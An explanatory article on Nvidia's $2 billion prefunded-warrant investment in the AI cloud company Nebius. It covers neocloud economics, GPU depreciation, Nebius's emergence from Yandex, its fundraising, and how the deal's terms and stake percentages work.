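# Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Nebius

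## What Nebius sells and what Nvidia gains from it

On 11 March 2026 the American chip company Nvidia paid about $2 billion for the right to receive shares (a warrant) in Nebius Group, an Amsterdam company that rents out data centers full of Nvidia's chips. The shares come to 8.3% of Nebius, according to Reuters' *Nebius Signs AI Infrastructure Deals with Meta Worth up to $27 Billion*. Five days later Nebius (2026) announced a five-year contract worth up to about $27 billion with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

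The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run most AI models. Nvidia sells most of these GPUs. Companies that mainly rent out AI computing, usually on Nvidia GPUs, are called neoclouds to distinguish them from the older, general-purpose clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Those three, along with Meta and a few other very large internet companies, are called hyperscalers.

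A neocloud's basic product is an hour of time on one GPU. In August 2026 the median price for an hour on an H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, was $4.17 at neoclouds and $7.89 at hyperscalers, according to commercial price trackers cited in sec-api.io's research note *Nebius Group N.V.* (2026). Nebius also sells software. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in AI cloud operator Nebius* (2026) lists hosted versions of common tools for building models, and a service called Token Factory that runs open-source models for customers who don't want to manage servers. Startups and ordinary companies buy these products, while a customer the size of Meta rents whole blocks of a data center for years at a time.

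### From a plot of land to a monthly bill

Arkady Volozh, Nebius's founder and chief executive, told investors in November 2025 that the company first secures land and an electricity supply, then builds the data center, then fills it with GPUs (*NBIS Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). The three steps differ enormously in cost, but all are capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, which here are land, buildings, power equipment and servers.

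Land and power take only about 1% of the total cost, so Volozh's policy was to secure as much power as possible and decide later how much of it to use. The industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) equates 5 gigawatts with the consumption of roughly 3.8 million homes. The gigawatts a neocloud announces may not all be in use. Contracted power, the amount a company has secured, can far exceed connected power, which has reached its sites, and active power, which is running customers' work. Nebius ended 2025 with 170 megawatts active, by sec-api.io's count, while it was aiming for several gigawatts under contract.

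The building, made up of the shell, the electrical and cooling equipment, and the batteries, accounts for another 18–20%. Time is often the constraint here. Sec-api.io's note gives waits of three to four years for a grid connection in the busiest parts of two large American grids, and more than 160 weeks for a substation transformer. Neoclouds can avoid some of this by leasing space in someone else's data center, as Nebius's larger rival CoreWeave mostly does. Nebius owns around 75% of its footprint, according to Morningstar's *This European AI Cloud Stock Is Up Over 300% for the Year*. Owning costs more upfront but gives the company more control over its sites, and a building outlasts several generations of chips.

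The remaining 80% or so goes on the GPUs. Volozh told investors that Nebius would buy them only when demand was contracted or "clearly visible". If the company keeps to that rule, it is much less likely to face the worst outcome for a neocloud, which is owning expensive chips that nobody has ordered. The rule leaves some room for judgment, because "clearly visible" demand is still a forecast. It also covers only the start of a chip's life. A customer may sign for two years, and Nebius would then still need someone to rent the same GPUs in years three, four and five.

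In late 2025, Nebius had sold all its capacity, and Marc Boroditsky, speaking for the sales side on the same call, described "learning to say no to customers". Nebius had received potential orders worth $4 billion in a quarter when the whole group's revenue was $146 million. Later prices support this account of demand, which executives on an earnings call have every reason to talk up. In the second quarter of 2026, according to sec-api.io, Nebius signed deals for older GPUs at prices more than 30% higher than in the previous quarter.

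A neocloud's chips lose value while it rents them to customers. Newer GPUs do more work per dollar and per watt, so an old one eventually rents for less than it costs to run, unless it breaks first. Accountants record this loss as depreciation, spreading the purchase price over the years the company expects to use the chip and counting part of it as a cost each year. That yearly cost uses no cash, because the company paid for the chip when it bought it.

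### An illustration with round numbers

Consider a hypothetical neocloud that builds a 100-megawatt data center for $4 billion. Following Volozh's proportions, it spends $40 million on land and power, $760 million on the building and $3.2 billion on GPUs. The company buys the land at the start of year one, builds for two years, installs the GPUs and opens at the start of year three. When fully rented, the site brings in $1.5 billion a year, and electricity, staff and repairs cost $400 million a year.

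The company has spent $4 billion before it sends its first bill. After that it keeps $1.1 billion a year and recovers its spending around August of year six. If the GPUs last five years, they go out of use at the end of year seven, so all the profit on the first set of chips, about $1.5 billion, comes in the last sixteen months.

Annual profit depends heavily on the assumptions about how long the GPUs last and how many are rented. The table spreads the cost of land and building over 20 years, holds running costs fixed and excludes interest, head-office costs and tax.

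| Illustrative case | Rent per year | Running costs | Depreciation | Profit before interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rented, GPUs last five years | $1,500m | $400m | $680m | $420m |
| Fully rented, GPUs last four years | $1,500m | $400m | $840m | $260m |
| Fully rented, GPUs last three years | $1,500m | $400m | $1,107m | –$7m |
| 80% rented, GPUs last five years | $1,200m | $400m | $680m | $120m |
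| 80% rented, GPUs last four years | $1,200m | $400m | $840m | –$40m |

If a fifth of the GPUs sit idle, the company loses more than two thirds of its profit, because almost all of its costs remain. A 20% fall in rents would have the same effect. Interest reduces the profit further. If the company had borrowed $3 billion of the $4 billion at 7%, it would owe $210 million a year in interest, half the profit in the best case.

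The example's rent of $15 million a year per megawatt is a middling figure. Sec-api.io puts Nebius's base for 2026 at $12 million, which would give the illustrative site the same $120 million profit as leaving a fifth of its GPUs idle. Newer contracts are worth more. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), deals that Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026 were worth over $25 million a year per megawatt, and the company put the payback time for comparable one- to three-year contracts at 19 months. (These two figures imply spending of about $40 million per megawatt, the basis for the example's $4 billion.) Nebius counts payback in revenue, before running costs, so recovering the cash takes somewhat longer. Even so, a three-year contract at that price would pay for the illustrative site before it expired,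 and the lifetime of the chips would matter much less. Whether a neocloud is a good business in 2026 depends a great deal on whether such prices last.

Prepayment also changes when the money arrives, covering the funding gap at the start of a project. ServerNews reports that customers' advance payments on the qualifying third-quarter contracts covered more than 100% of the associated capital expenditure, up from 50–60% a quarter earlier. But the neocloud will not collect that rent again later, and it still has to deliver the computing on time and at the agreed price.

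### How long a GPU lasts

Nobody knows very well how long servers and network equipment will remain useful, and companies have some freedom to choose the lifespan they assume in their accounts. At the start of 2026, Nebius lengthened its assumption from four years to five. Sec-api.io calculated that the second-quarter operating loss of $176 million would have been about $241 million under the old assumption, with the same chips doing the same work.

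Depreciation also explains how Nebius made an operating loss in a quarter when its adjusted EBITDA was 41% of revenue. Adjusted EBITDA is a company's own measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and selected other items, so it leaves out a neocloud's largest cost. Depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for intangible assets) equalled 45% of Nebius's revenue that quarter.

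Five years is within the usual range. Alphabet, Google's parent, and the software company Oracle assume six years, Meta assumes 5 to 5.5, and Microsoft assumes anything from two to six. Amazon has cut its figure for some equipment from six years to five. The investor Michael Burry thinks these estimates are much too generous. He has argued that if the true figure is two to three years, the big cloud companies will overstate their profits by more than $176 billion in total over 2026–2028. The profit at the illustrative site disappeared when the assumed life fell to three years.

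Rental prices in 2026 are evidence against the gloomier view that GPUs are worn out or obsolete after three years. The H100 was about four years old by then, and its rental price was rising. But GPUs were in short supply, so the increase is little evidence of what a four-year-old chip will rent for once the supply of new ones catches up. That matters because a neocloud buying GPUs in 2026 needs tenants for them until about 2031.

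### Why a company with its own data centers rents

It seems odd for Microsoft and Meta to pay a smaller company like Nebius to own GPUs for them, since they can borrow more cheaply and have built far more data centers. They are also still building heavily. Meta plans capital expenditure of $130–145 billion in 2026, and the four biggest spenders together plan $720–745 billion, according to sec-api.io.

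Large technology companies rent from neoclouds such as Nebius mainly because they can't build fast enough themselves. A news report carried by LexisNexis in November 2025 described capacity constraints at even the largest cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, and by the summer of 2026 Amazon was warning that it would be short of capacity through 2027. When a new grid connection takes three or four years, a neocloud that already has power and a half-finished building can supply capacity sooner. Meta is also trying to build better models, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the contract as part of an aggressive effort to compete with the leading ones. A year's delay could cost Meta more than the premium it pays to rent.

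Early access to new hardware is another attraction. Nebius will supply part of Meta's capacity from one of the first large installations of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems. In its announcement, Nebius tied Meta's commitment to buy further capacity to that early access.

Renting also shifts some risk from hyperscalers to Nebius. A hyperscaler on a five-year contract doesn't bear the risk that the chips will be worth little in year six. If it needs less computing than it expected, it can let the contract lapse, whereas an owner would still have the building. If the shortage ends, hyperscalers will probably fill their own data centers first and drop rented ones as contracts expire.

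### What Nvidia gets out of it

Hyperscalers are Nvidia's biggest customers, and some also compete with it. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, Amazon has a line called Trainium, and Microsoft and Meta have chip programs too. Jobs that move to these chips no longer need Nvidia GPUs. Having an alternative also lets these few, very large buyers bargain harder over price. Nebius has no chip of its own to promote and has built its business around Nvidia's.

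Buyers other than the hyperscalers already provide a large part of Nvidia's data center revenue. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, that revenue was $107.6 billion, with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from a group that Nvidia calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Revenue from this group had nearly tripled in a year, which implies that its share of data center revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, had pointed to the same trend to answer talk of an AI bubble, telling investors that customers beyond the hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data center business (Fortune, 2026). Their share stayed about the same in the following quarter.

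This probably overstates how far Nvidia has spread its risk. The group includes governments and ordinary companies as well as neoclouds, and some of what the neoclouds buy ends up serving hyperscalers. If Nvidia sorts its sales by who buys the chips, the GPUs that Nebius installs for Meta count as sales outside the hyperscalers, although the demand is Meta's. Nvidia still benefits, because the capacity that Meta rents from Nebius runs on Nvidia chips and not on Meta's own. How large the neoclouds will become is very uncertain. Sec-api.io's note cites the research firms Synergy, which expects a market of about $400 billion by 2031, and Gartner, whose figures imply roughly $53 billion in 2030.

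Nvidia wrote in its August 2026 quarterly filing, quoted by sec-api.io, that AI clouds and model developers have plenty of demand but lack long-term infrastructure contracts and "investment-grade financing capacity". They would buy more GPUs if they could pay for them. ServerNews puts Nebius's 2026 capital expenditure at $27 billion. If Volozh's 80% still holds, about $22 billion of that goes on GPUs and the servers around them, roughly eleven times what Nvidia paid for its warrant. Critics call such arrangements circular financing because, as The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026) noted, Nvidia is putting money into companies that will use it to buy Nvidia's chips.

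## How Nebius grew out of Yandex and came to need the money

Nebius Group was originally called Yandex N.V. and was the Dutch parent company of Yandex, the Russian search and internet business. Yandex launched its search engine in 1997, set up the Dutch parent in 2007, and raised $1.3 billion by listing it on Nasdaq in 2011. Foreign investors therefore owned shares in a Dutch company that earned nearly all its money in Russia.

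Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made that arrangement unworkable. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares on 28 February and kept it suspended for nearly 32 months, according to Nebius (2024).

### The sanctions on Volozh

In June 2022 the European Union imposed sanctions on Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive. According to East-West Digital News' *Yet another Yandex woe*, the EU accused Yandex of promoting Russian state media in its search results and of demoting or removing content critical of the Kremlin, including material about the war. The EU also described Volozh as a leading businessperson in industries that gave the Russian government substantial revenue.

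Volozh immediately resigned as chief executive and director, which helped keep the sanctions from applying to the company. A Volozh family trust held Class B shares with 45.3% of the votes but only an 8.6% economic interest, according to Interfax's *Volozh stands down as Yandex CEO following EU sanctions* (2022). Yandex argued that Volozh was not a controlling shareholder and that the sanctions therefore didn't apply to the company. Volozh also promised not to give the trust voting instructions while the sanctions lasted, and the trust was to follow the board's recommendations.

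In August 2023 Volozh publicly condemned the invasion as "barbaric" and stressed that he had lived in Israel since 2014. RFE/RL's *EU Removes Yandex Co-Founder Volozh From Sanctions List* called the condemnation an apparent effort to distance himself from the Kremlin. The EU lifted the sanctions in March 2024. Its published decision gave no reasons, according to Interfax's *EU removes former Yandex CEO Volozh from sanctions list*, so it isn't clear how much his statement influenced it. By then Yandex N.V. had agreed to sell its Russian business, and Volozh was free to run what remained.

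### What the Russian buyers took and what they left

The Kremlin had long pressed for full Russian ownership of Yandex, according to The Moscow Times (2024). In February 2024 Yandex N.V. agreed to sell all its businesses in Russia, and some in other countries, for 475 billion rubles (reported as between $5.2 billion and $5.4 billion). The buyers were a group of up to 50 Yandex managers, the oil company Lukoil, and businesses owned by three other investors, as Value The Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion* reported. The businesses sold accounted for more than 95% of the group's revenue, assets and employees.

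Yandex NV's sale of its Russian business was the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion, and the price included "a hefty discount", according to Cyprus Mail's *Yandex NV renamed Nebius Group after Russia split* (2024). Yandex NV had little bargaining power because its shares were frozen in New York and the Russian government wanted Russian owners.

The sale closed in two stages, the second in July 2024. Yandex N.V.'s *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* gives the total payment as $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of the company's own Class A shares, the ordinary listed kind. Yandex N.V. received about $180 million of the cash in Chinese yuan, outside Russia. The returned shares cut the number outstanding by about 45%, to 199 million including Class B. The company kept the returned shares "in treasury", meaning it could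 issue them again to employees or to raise money. The stated price and the cash received imply that it accepted them at roughly $16 each.

About 1,300 employees remained. The future core business had a data center in Finland, which the company soon planned to triple to 75 megawatts. By the end of the year, the business had around 400 engineers. Many of the skills a search company needs, such as designing servers and running large data centers, carry over to renting out GPUs.

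The company also kept four assets with little connection to that business:

- Avride, which develops self-driving cars and delivery robots.
- TripleTen, which retrains people for jobs in technology.
- Toloka, which supplies data for training and testing AI models.
- A minority stake in ClickHouse, a database company whose software originated at Yandex.

So the new company had cash, technical staff and a dormant Nasdaq listing, but it had sold almost everything that brought in revenue.

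### From a planned buyback to a $700 million share sale

In August 2024 shareholders approved the name Nebius Group and Volozh's appointment as executive director. They also authorized the company to buy back up to 81 million Class A shares at no more than $10.50 each, which would have cost about $850 million. The maximum price equalled the company's cash per share after the sale's taxes and costs, so it included nothing for the remaining business. The chairman, John Boynton, later said the board had wanted to offer an exit to old shareholders who had no interest in an AI company and had been unable to sell on Nasdaq since 2022.

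When trading resumed on 21 October 2024, Nebius had about $2 billion in cash and expected to have more than 20,000 GPUs by the end of the year. Its revenue was running at $120 million a year. The board dropped the buyback because the shares traded well above the $10.50 buyback price, so shareholders who wanted to sell could get more in the market.

In the same announcement, on 2 December, the company said it was raising $700 million from new investors. It would sell 33,333,334 Class A shares at $21 each in a private placement, a sale to selected investors rather than to the public. According to Nebius, the price was about 3% above the average since trading had resumed. A company short of money usually has to offer a discount, so the premium suggests that investors were keen.

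Volozh said that "dozens of very well known investors" had taken part, according to TechCrunch's *European AI infrastructure company Nebius nabs $700M from Nvidia, Accel, others*, but the company named only Nvidia, the venture capital firm Accel, and the investment manager Orbis, which invested through some of its clients' accounts.

Accel got the most influence of the investors. Accel partner Matt Weigand received the right to observe board meetings, and Nebius intended to nominate Weigand as a director in 2025. In its announcement, Nebius mentioned no board rights for Nvidia. Nebius also agreed to register the shares with the US Securities and Exchange Commission after its next annual report, so that the investors could resell them publicly.

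Nvidia bought 1,190,476 of the shares for about $25 million, less than 4% of the money raised. That gave it around 0.5% of Nebius, while a single Accel fund held about 1.95%, according to MarketBeat's report on the fund's purchase. The Next Web values Nvidia's stake at $33 million, or nearly $28 a share, well above what Nvidia paid. Nebius was already a preferred cloud provider in Nvidia's partner program, and Nvidia's name on the list of investors may have helped it more than the cash. By late 2025 Nebius was spending about $22 million a day on property and equipment.

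Nebius recorded the sale's expenses as costs of issuing treasury shares, which indicates that the shares it sold to Nvidia and the other investors were ones the Russian buyers had handed back a few months earlier.

### Growth in 2025 and the September fundraising

With the new money, Nebius expanded in the United States, where more than half of its clients were. It was leasing data center space in Kansas City, Missouri, according to Verdict's *Nebius secures $700m investment*. The company also raised its target for annualized run-rate revenue (the last month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to between $750 million and $1 billion by the end of 2025.

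It beat that target, ending the year at $1.25 billion. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was only $530 million because most of the growth came late in the year. Nebius also stopped counting Toloka's revenue as its own after an outside investment in Toloka ended Nebius's voting majority there.

The largest fundraising came in September 2025, days after Nebius announced its contract with Microsoft. The company sold $1 billion of Class A shares to the public at $92.50, more than four times the price Nvidia and the other investors had paid nine months earlier. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 1,621,621 shares, which took the total to about $1.15 billion, according to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025).

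The higher share price meant that raising money diluted existing shareholders much less. Nebius had issued 33.3 million shares to raise $700 million in 2024, but now needed only 12.4 million to raise $1.15 billion. A company whose share price is rising this fast can fund much of its expansion by selling small stakes, though this works much less well if the price falls.

Alongside the shares, Nebius sold convertible notes, which are bonds that the holder may exchange for shares at a set price. Investors accept low interest on these notes because they can gain if the share price rises. Half of the notes pay 1% a year and fall due in 2030, and the other half pay 2.75% and fall due in 2032, according to Nebius (2025). The company increased the planned sale from $2 billion to $2.75 billion, and the banks' options to buy more notes brought the total to about $3.16 billion. The shares and notes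 together raised about $4.3 billion.

Interest on the notes is about $59 million a year, less than 2% of the amount borrowed. This somewhat understates their cost because, according to Nebius's accounts, the amount repayable on its convertible notes grows until they mature, unless the holders convert them or the company retires them early. Conversion would also leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

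Over the whole year Nebius raised $4.16 billion from convertible notes, so about $1 billion came from notes sold outside the September offering.

### The accounts on the eve of the deal

Nebius (2026) published its 2025 results on 12 February 2026, four weeks before Nvidia's investment. The table shows them alongside the 2024 figures and the plans executives gave investors that day.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
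|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $92m | $530m | $3.0–3.4bn |
| Operating result | –$400m | –$596m | Further loss |
| Capital expenditure | $808m | $4.07bn | $16–20bn |
| Cash at year-end | $2.43bn | $3.68bn | Not given |

Nebius reported a $29 million profit from its continuing businesses in 2025, but only because the estimated value of its holdings in other companies rose by $599 million. The underlying business lost money, largely due to $404 million in depreciation and amortization.

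Nebius's cash flow looked healthier than its operating loss. According to the company, operations used about $430 million in the first nine months of the year, then brought in $834 million in the last three, mainly because customers paid in advance on long-term contracts. Its cash still fell by $1.2 billion that quarter because it spent $2.06 billion on property and equipment. At that rate of spending, and with no further money coming in, the $3.68 billion it held at the end of December would have lasted less than six months.

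Nebius planned to spend much faster than that. It had more than 2 gigawatts of contracted power in February, and it raised its goal for the end of 2026 from 2.5 gigawatts to more than 3. It announced nine new data centers on the day of the results, and its plans included a 240-megawatt site in France, according to Parameter's *Nebius (NBIS) Stock*. It had recently won approval for a campus of up to 1.2 gigawatts in Independence, Missouri.

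At the end of 2025, Nebius was using less than a tenth of its contracted power to run customers' work. Securing the rest had been cheap, but building 2 gigawatts of capacity and filling it with GPUs would cost about $80 billion, at the roughly $40 million per megawatt implied by Nebius's later contracts. The company was aiming for 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt of connected power by the end of 2026.

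### A gap of $6–8 billion

Chief financial officer Dado Alonso told investors that cash, existing operations and commitments would cover about 60% of Nebius's 2026 capital expenditure, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Nebius Group NV (NBIS) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Nebius still had to find the other 40%, or $6.4–8 billion.

The 60% amounted to $9.6–12 billion, but Nebius had only $3.68 billion in cash. It needed the other $6–8 billion to come in during the year, and its forecasts implied adjusted EBITDA of only $1.2–1.4 billion. Most of that would therefore have to come from customers' payments under long-term contracts, which the chief operating officer, Ophir Nave, called the most important source. Alonso expected those payments to continue as Nebius delivered the promised capacity, so serious construction delays could hold up some of the money for the next round of construction.

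Nave also told investors that Nebius had chosen to have no corporate debt. This is true only if convertible notes don't count, since the balance sheet showed $4.1 billion of long-term debt. But the company did have room to borrow in other ways, since it had no bank credit line and no loans secured on its equipment or contracts. Alonso said it was exploring both corporate debt and asset-backed loans.

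Nebius could also sell new shares gradually at the market price, through a program it had set up but never used. Alonso promised to be careful about diluting shareholders, and Nave had no concrete plans to use the program soon.

Nebius also owned a stake in ClickHouse, which Nave put at over 25%. Alonso cited reports that investors had recently valued ClickHouse at about $15 billion. On those figures the stake was worth around $3.75 billion, slightly more than Nebius's cash. But shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and Nave expected the stake to become more valuable, which was a reason to hold on to it.

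Nebius was therefore not about to run out of money. It could have ordered fewer GPUs, since Volozh's policy was to buy them late, once demand was clear, but it would then have grown more slowly. Executives had promised run-rate revenue of $7–9 billion by the end of 2026. Most of the capacity needed to reach that figure was due to start operating in the second half of the year, so Nebius would have to pay much of the bill before the revenue arrived. Nvidia's $2 billion would cover between a quarter and a third of the gap.

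## The terms of the $2 billion purchase

Nvidia and Nebius signed the deal on 11 March 2026, and Nebius issued the warrant the same day. The companies wrote in their joint press release that Nvidia "will invest" $2 billion, but Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Nebius, wrote that Nvidia "has invested" it. The announced terms don't split the payment into installments or make it depend on Nebius finishing data centers or ordering a certain number of GPUs.

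Nebius summarized the terms in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It attached the press release but not the purchase agreement or the warrant, so some terms are public only in outline.

### What Nvidia bought

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. The holder of an ordinary warrant pays a small sum for that right, and pays for the shares later if their price has risen enough to make it worthwhile. The holder of a prefunded warrant pays almost the whole price at the start. Nvidia's prefunded warrant covers 21,065,936 Class A shares. On top of its $2 billion, Nvidia owes only $0.0001 per share when it exercises the warrant, or about $2,107 for all of them.

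Nvidia therefore takes nearly the same risk as a shareholder. If Nebius's share price fell to $50, Nvidia could still collect its shares, but it would have lost almost half its money. The holder of an ordinary warrant to buy at $95 would lose only the small sum paid for it, though the warrant would be useless unless the price recovered.

The warrant has no fixed expiry date. According to Nebius, it ends only when Nvidia has exercised it in full, which Nvidia can do in stages. The number of shares can change through "certain adjustments", which Nebius didn't list. Warrants normally adjust for share splits, so if Nebius replaced every share with two, Nvidia would be entitled to about 42 million shares.

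Nebius can deliver new shares or ones it holds in treasury. At the end of March, it held 68.1 million Class A shares in treasury, more than three times as many as the warrant requires (Nebius, 2026). Many of these probably came from Yandex's Russian buyers at about $16 each, and if Nebius delivered those, it would be reselling them to Nvidia for almost six times as much. Other shareholders' stakes shrink equally in either case, because treasury shares carry no votes or dividends until the company reissues them. An investor with 1% of Nebius before the exercise would have about 0.92% afterwards.

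The announced terms include no interest and no repayment date. Investors in Nebius's convertible notes can ask for their money back at maturity if the share price has done badly, but Nvidia can't. This makes the $2 billion safer for Nebius than borrowed money. If construction runs late or rents fall, Nebius won't need cash to repay Nvidia.

Nebius intends to spend the money on its "Full-Stack AI Cloud" and on "greenfield" data centers, which it builds from scratch. A full-stack cloud includes everything from the servers to the software customers use, so this description covers nearly all of Nebius's main business. The company didn't say how it would divide the money, and the published terms don't require it to buy Nvidia's chips. Such a requirement would make little practical difference, because Nebius already builds its data centers around those chips. Even if it spent Nvidia's $2 billion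 entirely on land and buildings, that would free $2 billion of its other funds for GPUs.

### The six-month lock-up

Nvidia agreed not to sell the warrant, or any shares obtained through it, for six months, until 11 September 2026. It also agreed not to pledge either as security for a loan during that time. Nebius could waive these limits in writing. The published restriction didn't apply to the shares Nvidia had bought in December 2024.

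The six-month lock-up is short for an investment that the companies presented as part of a partnership lasting until 2030. US rules generally make investors wait about that long before reselling unregistered shares on the market, so the lock-up may have added little to Nvidia's existing limits, though it did rule out a private sale or a pledge of the shares. The announced terms do not limit how much Nvidia can sell after September.

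Nvidia can sell its shares more easily if Nebius has agreed to register them with the SEC. Nebius' *Share Purchase Agreement* (2024) included that promise to investors in the December 2024 placement. Nebius did not mention a similar promise in its March summary, but its unpublished agreement with Nvidia could contain one.

### Why use a warrant

Neither company has publicly explained why it chose a warrant. The Next Web (2026) noted that the deal "is not a straightforward equity purchase", though it effectively makes Nvidia a major shareholder.

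A warrant lets Nebius receive the cash at once and issue the shares later, which has little advantage over selling ordinary shares because that would have raised the cash just as quickly. Delaying the dilution is mostly cosmetic, since investors know the shares are coming. When accountants calculate earnings per share, they also generally include shares that a holder can obtain for almost nothing.

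Nvidia had more to gain from the delay. Under US merger law, a company buying a large block of voting shares may have to notify the authorities and wait before completing the purchase. Buying a warrant generally doesn't trigger this requirement because a warrant has no votes, but exercising the warrant can trigger it. Nvidia could therefore pay in March and deal with any review later. It might not have needed clearance anyway, because the law exempts passive stakes of up to 10% and some purchases of foreign companies' shares.

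Nvidia can also control how many voting shares it holds by exercising the warrant in stages. Investors often use prefunded warrants to stay below an ownership level that would bring extra legal duties, and many such warrants include a cap for this purpose. Nebius wrote that exercise was subject to "certain conditions", which could include a cap, but it didn't specify them.

Regulatory convenience seems the most likely reason for the structure, but this is a guess based on how companies usually use these warrants. Secrecy is a poor explanation because the companies immediately announced the investment and the number of shares.

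### The price of $94.94

Nvidia agreed to pay $94.94 a share, according to *Nvidia to invest $2 billion in neocloud Nebius* (2026), a Reuters story in The Manila Times. Nebius didn't state the price in its summary, but dividing $2 billion by the 21,065,936 shares gives the same figure. That is the most whole shares $2 billion can buy at that price, with about $36 left over, so the companies almost certainly agreed on the price first and calculated the number of shares from it.

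Nebius's shares closed at about $96.40 the day before the announcement, as calculated from two reports of the gains that followed. The Manila Times reported that the shares rose 13.8% to $109.72 on the announcement, and Bloomberg Law reported a 15% rise to $110.82 at another point in the day.

Nvidia therefore paid about 1.5% less than the market price, saving roughly $31 million. The companies haven't said how they set the price. They may have averaged the share price over several days or negotiated a small discount from the latest close.

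Nvidia's 1.5% discount was modest for a private placement, where buyers often get a discount because they can't resell immediately. Nvidia also paid 2.6% more than the $92.50 a share that public investors had paid in September 2025, and about four and a half times the $21 it had paid itself in December 2024. It paid about the market price that week, so it was not using the share price to subsidize a customer.

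The rise in the share price gave Nvidia a paper gain of about $311 million on the day of the announcement. Nebius's existing shares gained roughly $3.4 billion in value, more than Nvidia had invested. Selling new shares slightly below the market price doesn't by itself make existing shares more valuable, so investors must have been responding to something else. They may have seen the deal as Nvidia's endorsement of Nebius, or expected the partnership to bring more customers and cheaper financing.

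### Why the stake appears as 8.3%, 9.3% and 0.5%

News reports and official filings give very different sizes for Nvidia's holding, mostly because only some count the warrant and because they measure the holding against different sets of Nebius's shares.

At the end of March, Nebius had 220,406,311 Class A shares and 33,491,883 Class B shares outstanding, or 253,898,194 in total. The 21,065,936 shares under the warrant equal 8.3% of that total, the figure The Manila Times reported. Once Nebius issued the warrant shares, the total would rise to about 275 million, and Nvidia's purchase would make up 7.7% of the company.

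The 9.3% figure comes from a Schedule 13G that Nvidia filed with the SEC in July 2026. Investors use this form to report passive stakes of more than 5% in a class of a company's voting shares. The SEC bases the calculation on beneficial ownership, which includes shares an investor has the right to acquire within 60 days.

Quartz reported that Nvidia disclosed a position of about 22.26 million shares. The warrant shares and the 1,190,476 shares from December 2024 add up to 22,256,412, so Nvidia doesn't seem to have bought any other Nebius shares or sold any. Nebius's stock still rose 7% before the market opened the next day. If the disclosure caused that rise, investors were reacting to a purchase that both companies had announced four months earlier.

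For a Schedule 13G, an investor compares its holding with one class of shares, here Class A, and adds its own warrant shares to the total. Using Nebius's count from the end of March, the calculation is:

22,256,412 ÷ (220,406,311 + 21,065,936) = 9.2%

That is slightly less than the 9.3% Nvidia reported. To get 9.3%, the number of Class A shares before the exercise would have to be between about 217 million and 220 million. Nvidia probably used an earlier share count, since Nebius doesn't publish one every day and investors can generally rely on the latest figure in a company's reports.

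The third figure, 1,190,476 shares, comes from Form 13F, a quarterly report of large investors' US-traded holdings. The form covers only securities on an official SEC list, mostly exchange-traded shares. Nvidia's warrant doesn't trade, so Nvidia leaves it out and reports only the shares it bought in 2024, which are about 0.5% of Nebius. Its 13F filings therefore omit about 95% of its Nebius position.

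The table applies these methods to Nebius's share count at the end of March. It excludes any shares that Nebius might issue to employees or holders of its convertible notes.

| What the figure measures | Nvidia's shares | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant, as the press reported it | 21.07m | 253.9m shares of both classes | 8.3% |
| Warrant, after full exercise | 21.07m | 275.0m shares of both classes | 7.7% |
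| Beneficial ownership | 22.26m | 241.5m Class A shares, including the warrant's | 9.2% |
| Shares listed on Form 13F | 1.19m | 253.9m shares of both classes | 0.5% |
| Whole position, after full exercise | 22.26m | 275.0m shares of both classes | 8.1% |

The 8.1% in the last row is the best measure of the stake Nvidia would have in Nebius. The 9.3% figure is correct for Class A shares under the SEC's rules, but it overstates Nvidia's share of the whole company because it leaves out Class B shares.

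### When Nvidia could take the shares

The March and July filings seem inconsistent about when Nvidia could first exercise the warrant. In March, Nebius wrote that Nvidia could do so "at any time" from the day of issue, "subject to certain conditions". In its July Schedule 13G, Nvidia gave 11 September 2026 as the earliest date.

The date of the July filing supports Nvidia's version. The warrant shares would first have counted toward Nvidia's beneficial ownership on 13 July, 60 days before 11 September. That day, its holding would have risen from about half a percent of the Class A shares to more than 9%, passing the 5% reporting threshold. If Nvidia could have exercised the warrant immediately, it would have passed the threshold on 11 March. Passive investors generally have five business days to report, so its Schedule 13G would have been due on 18 March.

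Both statements can still be true, because one of the conditions that Nebius mentioned but didn't describe may have been a six-month wait ending on the same day as the lock-up. "At any time" would then be rather misleading, though not false. The conditions might also include regulatory clearance or a limit on the size of Nvidia's holding.

Whether Nvidia could exercise the warrant in March mattered mainly for voting. It couldn't have sold the shares before September without Nebius's agreement, but exercising the warrant in March would have let it vote them at any shareholder meeting held over the summer.

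It is unclear whether Nvidia has exercised the warrant since 11 September. If it did and kept the shares, they would appear in its next 13F filing, and Nebius's count of outstanding Class A shares would rise by about 21 million. The increase in the 13F figure could easily be mistaken for a new purchase, though exercising the warrant would cost Nvidia only another $2,107. Nvidia's beneficial ownership figure would hardly change, because it already includes the warrant.

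Nvidia has little reason to exercise the warrant soon, because it doesn't expire and its value already follows the share price. Nvidia would have to exercise it to get shares that it could vote or sell on the stock exchange.

### Votes and control

Nvidia's share of the votes would be much smaller than its share of the company. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, so the Class B shares make up about 13% of Nebius but carry 60% of the votes.

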